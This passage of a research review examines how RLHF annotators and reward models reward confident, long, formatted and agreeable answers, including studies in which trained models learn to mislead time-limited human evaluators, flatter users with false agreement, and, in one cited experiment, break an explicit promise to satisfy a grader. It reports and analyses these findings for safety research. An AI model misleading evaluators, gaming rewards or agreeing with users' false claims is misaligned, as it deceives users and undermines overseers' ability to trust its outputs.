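Across the 1,500 outputs, overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues say the causal direction is unclear, since a confident tone may raise ratings or good answers may seem more assertive. The hidden instructions provide some evidence that tone affects ratings, because asking for assertiveness slightly raised quality ratings and asking for caution produced the lowest ones. However, the cautious outputs included many refusals, so some of the drop in their ratings was deserved.

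The researchers also found that at the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because the two models differ in many other ways, but the comparison shows that an answer can earn a high rating without sounding especially sure.

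It is reasonable to want confidence from a source that is right. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) say that a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. In the painkiller example, confidence makes the right dose more useful and the wrong dose more dangerous. An annotator who has not checked the dose cannot apply this ranking, and if they reward confidence anyway, the wrong dose gains as much from it as the right one.

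### Length, formatting and citations

Readers can notice a response's confidence, length, bold type, lists and number of citations without checking anything. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate errors by language models, reports that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Both the evaluators and the analysts who reviewed the work described an overwhelming mental load.

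Citations show the shortcut most clearly, because they are easy to count but checking them means opening the source. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from models that can search the web. A citation that supported its claim raised an answer's chances of being preferred, with a coefficient of 0.29, and an irrelevant citation raised them almost as much, at 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

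By contrast, researchers judging answers about scientific literature in *SciArena* (2025) favoured citations that supported the text. Length also influenced them less, with a coefficient of 0.141 against 0.33 in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. A one-standard-deviation lead in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar lead in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. Length had no significant effect. Expertise probably makes people rely less on shortcuts, although the scientific questions also differ from those the public asks.

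A longer answer may cover more of the question, and lists can make instructions easier to follow. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem, as one would expect if people wanted completeness. People may therefore choose long, well-formatted answers either to save effort in judging or because those answers are better.

### Controlling for style

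Websites that rank models by public vote have tried to remove the influence of style statistically. The best-known method comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = logistic(s(A) − s(B) + g·z).

Here s is the strength of each model, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is the weight voters give that difference. For length, z is the difference in tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by the total for both answers, so z is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The regression estimates s and g together, so that s ranks the models as if their answers had the same style. Length had the largest weight. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below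 most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The term g·z has the same form and the same weakness as the bias term that the first section added to the Bradley-Terry formula. If long answers tend to be more complete, g includes the value of completeness along with any bias, and the correction removes both. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and Arena, as the site is now called, repeated the warning when it began to control for positive tone.

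Later data show strong effects of style but don't establish their cause. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to favour answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people subconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that other differences between the models could explain the pattern.

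*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest recent analysis, covers about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare models. When the regression included only formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. Adding length and language features to the regression reduced the figure to 11%, which would raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%. Varied vocabulary raised the odds by 16.8%. These effects are small for a single vote, but removing them moved 36 of 116 models by ten or more places in the ranking.

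Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after a single message, but by only 3.1% when they had exchanged several messages with the models. The effect of vocabulary, which people notice only by reading, fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. This is consistent with bold text working as a shortcut for people who have read little. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ in other ways.

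If voters' liking for style were purely a bias, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to results on tests with answer keys. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for 38 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation with the index was 0.717 for the raw votes, 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after controlling for all the measured features. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they tried, although each difference was small enough to be chance. The benchmarks measure only part of what people want from a conversation, so these results do not prove that style is a sign of quality. Still, readers should not treat a style-controlled ranking as the true ranking, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing it alongside the raw one.

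### Pairs that differ in one feature

An experiment can come close to holding the content of an answer fixed, which a regression on votes can't do. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time: padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models.

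On average, people did not favour the added features. The correlation between a feature and the choices made was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. Lists were an exception, and people liked them almost as much as the reward models' scores would suggest. In the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had them, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it.

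Reward models can therefore learn biases that their annotators don't have. In ordinary data, an answer with technical terms may often be better for other reasons, and the annotator can choose it for those reasons while the reward model learns to score the terms. A slight imbalance in the data may be enough to create such a bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, added a small number of comparisons in which the answer with lists always won to a much larger dataset. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the share of otherwise identical pairs in which the reward model scored the list higher rose from 51% to 77.5%.

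### Biases that remain in reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available, on questions with known answers. An older model unfairly favored padded correct answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, favored short answers instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

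All five models tended to penalize hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. When only the correct answer had this phrase, the models' accuracy in picking it over the wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Between two wrong answers, all the models tended to score the direct one higher, though the researchers think the hedged one should score higher. The penalty resembles the one that Hosking's crowdworkers gave to cautious text, but Fein and colleagues did not trace where the models had learned it.

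Fein and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before it calculates a score. They averaged h over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the direction p from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. Then they removed that direction from every answer:

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

The models then penalised hedging less, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. They still scored the direct version higher when they could already identify the correct answer, but tended to score the hedged version higher when they could not. A similar correction reduced the length bias but did not work for the preference for agreeing with the user, because removing the direction for agreement also lowered the scores of answers that agreed with a user who was right.

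Correcting for one feature, such as length, can shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with RLHF and subtracted a penalty from the score for every token. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

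Checking existing comparisons would not have revealed this change, because it appears only in the answers that the policy writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of outputs can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature. They recommend measuring the length, confidence and correctness of the newly trained policy's answers. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that a bias had disappeared.

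## Checking answers and code under a time limit

Hosking's crowdworkers spent less than three minutes on each pair of texts, and their judgments could be checked only against the researchers' own labels. Answer keys and software tests are a firmer standard. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to score people's judgments of a model's answers and programs, before and after the model was trained with RLHF. They concluded that people make many errors under a time limit, and that ordinary RLHF trains models to exploit those errors. Other researchers later found serious faults in the study's RLHF training, which weaken the second conclusion far more than the first.

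### The answer key and the test suite

The questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset. Its passages, mostly science fiction stories, average 5,159 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. To set the answer key, Pang and colleagues had three to five people read each passage and answer its questions without a time limit, then took the majority of their answers and the question writer's. They dropped questions that most readers found ambiguous. When three new readers answered a sample of 367 questions, their majority matched the key 93.5% of the time. The key may therefore be wrong or debatable on a few percent of questions, too few to explain the error rates Wen and colleagues found.

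These questions are harder than most. Pang and colleagues gave each one to five people who had 45 seconds to search the passage and answer. They paid the question's writer a bonus if most of these people got it wrong but untimed readers got it right. For half of the questions in the dataset, most of the timed readers chose a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues cut the four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, so a random guess is right half the time.

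The programming problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Failing a test is good evidence of a mistake, but a program that passes them all may still fail on other inputs. The count of bad programs that people approved is therefore, if anything, too low.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

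For the questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each annotator saw the passage, the question, the two options, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which option was right, and they typically used all of it. A person reading about 240 words a minute would finish less than a fifth of an average passage in that time, so the annotators had to search for the relevant lines or rely on the argument.

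Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering checked the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided difficult inputs such as very large numbers.

Simple tests tend to miss the same mistakes. One faulty program passed all four tests that a student had written, and the student was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests. It would have had about a 0.5% chance (0.268⁴) of passing four tests drawn at random from the official set. Wen and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a point, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

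The correlations are better evidence that the students made the same mistakes. A student's verdict on a program had a correlation of 0.49 with the official result and 0.63 with another student's verdict. If the students had erred independently, their verdicts would have been correlated only because each tracked the truth, and the second figure would have been about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). Asking more students would therefore have helped less than the usual argument for majority voting suggests.

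Low pay probably doesn't explain the errors. A verdict on a question earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong, so even someone who was always wrong would have made $30 for an hour of three-minute judgments. For programs, the payment also depended on the student's stated confidence:

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Payment if right | Payment if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
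| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

The payments gave students a reason to look for the right answer, but not to report their doubts honestly. A student who thinks a verdict has probability p of being right can expect to earn 9p + (1 − p) dollars by claiming full confidence and 4p + 2(1 − p) dollars by claiming 75%. A student with no idea (p = 0.5) can expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately discouraged "unsure" and that nobody should treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

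The annotators were also better than a random sample. Wen and colleagues started with 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs. After a trial of ten items each, they removed those who were very inaccurate, agreed blindly with the model, cheated or worked carelessly.

### Error rates before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 2 7B to answer the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write the programs. They trained the question-answering model twice, with different reward models. The task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY passages, and the general one learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward matched the students' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59,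 but it is a substitute for human feedback.

The annotators then judged outputs for 250 questions or problems in each setting, without knowing which version of the model had written each output. An output counted as approved if the annotator's confidence in it was above 50%, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. The rates for wrong outputs cover only items that both versions got wrong.

| Setting | All verdicts that were errors, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Rise in approval |
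|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models had improved.

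Before RLHF, annotators did only slightly better than chance on the questions, and with the task-specific reward they did worse than chance. Carelessness can push the error rate towards 50%, but a higher rate requires judgments that systematically favor the wrong answer. With 250 questions, the margin of error is at least six percentage points either way, so this bias is probably real.

Most evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. Errors rose for 71% and 76% of the annotators in the two question settings and for 90% of the students. The evidence is weakest for programs, where there were only ten students and the p-value was 0.049. Less effort doesn't explain the increase, because students spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, although they were already close to the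 ten-minute limit.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and people approved wrong outputs much less often than after the main training. They took this as evidence that the flawed rewards had caused the problem.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on grade-school maths and rewarded only correct final answers, which made the solutions harder for people to evaluate in a limited time. When the researchers also rewarded correct solutions for getting a high score from a smaller checking model, people judged them more accurately, but the model solved fewer problems than when trained for correctness alone. An annotator's error rate therefore depends on how the output is written as well as on the time allowed.

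### Faults in the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll planned to build on the study by Wen and colleagues, but found problems when they reran its code. They first published their critique in December 2025, and a later version, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they doubt that the study shows how much ordinary RLHF, which uses annotators' feedback, has the same effect.

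The main fault in the task-specific reward was that the reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, both when it was trained on people's judgments and when it scored the policy. It could learn which arguments sounded right but could not check them. The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the people who made those judgments, as judges in earlier debate research, had not seen the whole story either. But they had other help, including a tool that marked whether a quotation came from the passage.

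The general reward model was trained on ordinary chat comparisons, so its training did not have this fault. But it too scored the policy's arguments without seeing the passage, and even a nearly perfect judge could not have reliably rewarded the right answers without that text.

In both question settings, the policy saw only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut the text to fit the question and passage within about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% lacked enough information to settle the question. When they reran the training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which is reasonable for a policy that cannot find the answer and gets no reward for finding it.

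In the first section's formula, r + bc, r is the quality that annotators mean to reward and c is confident wording. A reward model without the passage has hardly any information about r, so training can improve little besides c and similar features. An annotator with three minutes is in a better position because a quick search can still find the decisive sentence.

The faults were milder in the programming task. The training code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to read. They did not rerun this training, and wrote in the 2025 version that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

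That version also included a reply from the original authors, who said that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design and that they had never prompted the models to deceive or rewarded deception directly. They added that common training software shortens long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to do so. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

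The last argument is weak, because the study's own annotators had the passage and did better than chance before RLHF. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. The reply also describes the experiment as a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers build with a fault in order to study the fault. The original paper presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, which many readers would take to mean that the reward model was given the passage the questions were about.

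### The corrected rerun

Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one setting, the questions with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B to handle the longer text. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

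They then removed most of the passage again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passage had enabled the improvement. But the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. Chandna and colleagues attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this result suggests that the older model or the original instructions also contributed.

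The rerun also did not directly test whether training misleads people, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their policy was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured whether its wrong answers had become more convincing. The rerun removes the main support for the second conclusion in one setting but does not show that the conclusion is false. In the other question setting, the missing passage is enough reason to distrust the result. The programming result is the strongest of the three, but it rests on ten students and an invented reward.

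*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that training can teach models to please a grader. The researchers took copies of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training and trained them on documents that gave opposite accounts of what an automated grader rewards. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. These results are not direct evidence about human annotators.

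### The human error rates that survive

The critique concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models, not how people judged the outputs. Annotators had the whole passage, and the answer key and official tests did not depend on the training. The error rates from before RLHF (42.9%, 40.8% and 31.3%) therefore remain valid. The higher rates from after RLHF are also real measurements, but they describe judgments of unusual policies. For the questions, these policies had learned to give convincing answers but had little opportunity to give correct ones. A developer can't use the higher rates to estimate how much a properly built system would raise annotators' errors.

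The remaining figures apply to hard tasks with strict time limits. Chandna and colleagues found that even the published version of the pre-RLHF model answered B in 88.5% of cases. Counting "unsure" as a rejection also turned some honest doubts about correct outputs into errors. However, the screening had removed the worst annotators, so an unscreened group might have done worse.

Pang's hurried readers provide separate evidence that time matters. They saw no argument from a model for any answer, yet a majority of them chose wrongly on half of the questions, while untimed readers rarely did. Forty-five seconds is an extreme limit, and the writers were paid bonuses for questions that hurried readers would miss, but the comparison does not depend on RLHF.

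These were judgments of single outputs. If annotators made errors at the same rate when comparing a right answer with a wrong one, a 42.9% error rate would lead a reward model to score the right answer only 0.29 points higher, or log(57.1/42.9). At 6.5%, the rate at which Pang's untimed readers disagreed with the answer key, the difference would be 2.67 points.

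## Preference for agreement with the user, and how training magnifies it

Annotators may also favour a wrong answer because the user has already stated it. Suppose the user asking about the painkiller adds that they think a dose well above the limit is safe. One output agrees and gives a plausible reason, and another corrects the user. An annotator might choose the first because it sounds kinder or more convincing, or because the annotator already shared the user's belief.

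Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. Agreement alone is not sycophantic, since users are often right. Most of the research below therefore uses questions with known answers, such as trivia and common misconceptions, so that researchers can tell when a model endorses a user's false claim.

### What human comparisons reward

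In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Those assistants are long out of date, but the researchers also examined the human comparisons used to train such models.

They took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

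P(A chosen over B) = logistic(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

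This regression pools users who were right with users who were wrong, so its weight for agreement doesn't measure error. To measure error, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains, and sorted them by the plausibility Claude 2 assigned them. For each one they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. For the persuasive answer, they generated 4,096 versions with a model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

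The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. The correction's lack of explanation probably contributed as much to that result as a preference for agreement did, because the researchers had polished the agreeing answer and left the correction short. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing answer usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

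Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were not the users who held the false beliefs, and they had to tell good arguments for true claims from good arguments for false ones without looking anything up. Their errors are therefore better evidence of bounded cognition than of a wish to hear agreement. Some may not have been errors, because the paper concedes that a few of the machine-written misconceptions may be true, although one of the researchers checked them with a web search and GPT-4. The hardest group includes the claim that learning music helps people think, which a careful annotator could defend.

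A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to grade answers in real comparison data on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to separate users' valid claims from invalid ones. On a test set, the model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was chosen than the less agreeable one.

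| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries meant to capture diverse values. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. They add that people may reward agreement because the user is right, but the reward model may still learn to favor agreement in general. Reward models learned to favor lists and jargon in much the same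 way.

The +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the most worrying figure in the table, but it also rests on the weakest measure, because there is no answer key for judging whether someone's account of a quarrel with a friend is "invalid".

### How training changes the rate of agreement

A preference for agreement in the data doesn't always make the trained model more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers with Claude 2's reward model, reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy. But best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, reduced two of the three kinds they measured.

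Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what determines the direction. They began with the usual training objective. If the policy could give any probability to any answer, the best solution would be

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) × e^(ηr(x, y)) / Z.

Here π₀ is the starting policy, r is the score and η is the optimisation pressure. Z is the average of e^(ηr) over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its score. If one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7 when η is 1, and by 148 when η is 5. Real training only approximates this solution.

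Now take a prompt in which the user makes a false claim. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the claim and 0 for one that corrects it, so that the average of A is the rate of agreement. After training, this average equals the starting policy's average of A × e^(ηr), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting rate gives

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(ηr)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the starting policy's answers. Agreement rises if agreeing answers tend to have the larger values of e^(ηr), and falls if correcting answers do.

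Let p be the starting rate of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(ηr) among agreeing and correcting answers. The change is then

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting policy is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, and close to zero when it almost always corrects them. Weak training therefore does little to increase agreement with the user in a model that reliably gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

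When η is small, e^(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr, and the change is approximately

ηp(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers).

Shapira and colleagues call the difference in brackets the mean reward gap. Under weak optimisation pressure, the sign of this gap alone determines whether agreement on a prompt rises or falls.

### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

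The gap comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Let P be the share of annotators who would choose the agreeing answer in such a pair. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds of that choice:

B = average of log[P / (1 − P)] over mixed pairs.

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between its two reward scores, so B equals the mean reward gap.

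In the simplest case, there is one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. Annotators choose the agreeing one 60% of the time, so the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 points. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^η. If the starting policy agrees 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Training raises those odds to 0.64 (a 39% chance of agreeing) at η = 1 and to 3.25 (76%) at η = 5.

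The trained policy thus agrees with the user more often than the annotators chose agreement. If only 45% of them had chosen it, the same pressure of 5 would have lowered the policy's rate of agreement from 30% to 14%. A modest change in the annotators' choices, from slightly against agreement to somewhat in favour of it, therefore determines whether the policy mostly corrects the user.

In this example, best-of-N selection is even less sensitive to how strongly annotators prefer agreement, because it uses only the order of the scores. It selects the agreeing answer whenever one appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7^N. That probability is 76% for four samples and over 99% for 16, and it would be the same if annotators had preferred agreement 51% of the time.

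With more than two answers, it is not enough for the agreeing ones to win most mixed pairs, because B averages log-odds and a few crushing defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose annotators choose nine out of ten agreeing answers over the correction 60% of the time. The tenth contains something absurd, and they choose it only 1% of the time. Then

B = 0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = 0.365 − 0.460 = −0.095.

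Raters are more likely to choose the agreeing answer in 90% of the pairs, and they choose it 54% of the time overall. But the gap is negative, so very weak training would reduce agreement.

Stronger training would increase agreement, because it soon removes the absurd answer and the other nine then become more likely because of their higher scores. In this example, agreement rises above its starting rate of 30% once η passes about 0.1, and reaches 37% at η = 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reverse can also happen. A few correcting answers with very high scores can make strong training reduce agreement even though the mean gap is positive. A developer who wants to predict the effect of strong training therefore needs m₁ and m₀, not just the two average scores.

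Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and then B and the gap can even have opposite signs. The paper limits how far apart they can be. If all the probabilities in mixed pairs, both real and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions are wrong by ε on average, then

gap ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)].

With B = 0.41 and δ = 0.1, the gap must be positive if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points.

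B can be positive even when annotators favour neither side of a debate, because they may favour agreement both with a user who says a diet works and with one who says it doesn't. Balancing the opinions in a dataset would therefore not remove the bias.

### Gaps in open reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in three small open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used prompts from Sharma's tests, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. They then compared the average scores that the reward models gave each set.

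The agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the share was similar for all three reward models. A developer who looked only at the average over all prompts might conclude that the reward model favours accuracy and miss the large minority of prompts where it favours agreement.

The size of that minority is uncertain. The two instructions may have changed the tone and length of the answers as well as how much they agreed with the user, and the researchers did not control for this. Agreement also wasn't always a mistake, since one of the listed prompt templates has the user suggest the correct answer, and one of the example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour.

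The researchers then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by sign and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement with the user's claim rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. This matches the derivation, and it would explain how the same reward model could increase sycophancy in some of Sharma's tests and reduce it in others.

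The same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers, so the test is less demanding than it may sound. It shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, but not that annotators caused the gap, because the researchers never calculated B from people's choices. The work links annotators to the reward model through a theorem, supported by separate evidence that comparison data modestly favour agreement.

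### Agreement that was there before

The derivation explains how far the rate of agreement moves from its starting level, but not where that level comes from. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced agreement with the user through 13 open models from five families, from the base model to the released version. They used multiple-choice questions and measured whether the model's answer changed and how far its probabilities moved.

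The study found two behaviours with different origins. Before any training on comparisons, every base model moved towards B when the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and moved further if the claim came from a professor than if it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. When the user objected to a correct answer, base models mostly kept it, but every model with further training gave it up more often.

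Even this second behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and before any training on comparisons. Training on comparisons then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family of models and increased it in the OLMo 2 family. Most of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so the pattern may differ in large models that reason before answering. Still, the result is a good reason not to blame annotators for all the sycophancy in a released model. In the example above, they are responsible for the rise from 30% to 76% but not for the initial 30%.

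### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction. When the user's claim is false, training would use the score

r(x, y) − λA(x, y), with λ = log(m₁/m₀) / η,

or with λ at zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the two-answer example, m₁/m₀ is 1.5^η, so λ is ln 1.5 at any pressure. The penalty cancels the gap exactly, and agreement stays at 30%. It doesn't fall below that, because the aim is only to stop training from making things worse.

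The corrected policy is closer to what ordinary RLHF would have produced than any other policy that agrees no more often than the starting policy. Distance here is measured by KL divergence, which the training penalty also uses. The proof suggests that the correction gives up as little as possible of what training improved, but nobody has yet compared it with cruder penalties in practice. Finding a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper proposes a single value that holds agreement constant on average. Shapira and colleagues note that Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting an agreement signal in best-of-N selection.

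The difficulty is measuring A, because a person or model has to detect agreement in every answer the policy writes. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse that belief through what it leaves out. If the detector misses this kind of agreement, training will push the policy towards it. Even an accurate detector could do harm, because the penalty should apply only when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues ran into this problem with their own correction for agreement. A developer who can reliably tell which claims are false could often reward correct answers directly instead.

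Shapira and colleagues take their analysis as support for replacing human judgments with written rules or AI judges. A more recent paper, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), gives reason to doubt this. It describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, an open Google model that judged answers by the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. When the researchers penalised sycophancy, ratings of identical texts depended less on whether the user had said they liked the text.

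Bhattacharjee and colleagues found one way that AI judges can acquire the bias. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for desirable values, and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with 20 such rubrics, one at a time. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics emphasised the opposite values. The researchers had selected values that seemed likely to produce this effect, so a typical rubric would probably cause an even smaller difference.

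### People who judge answers to their own prompts

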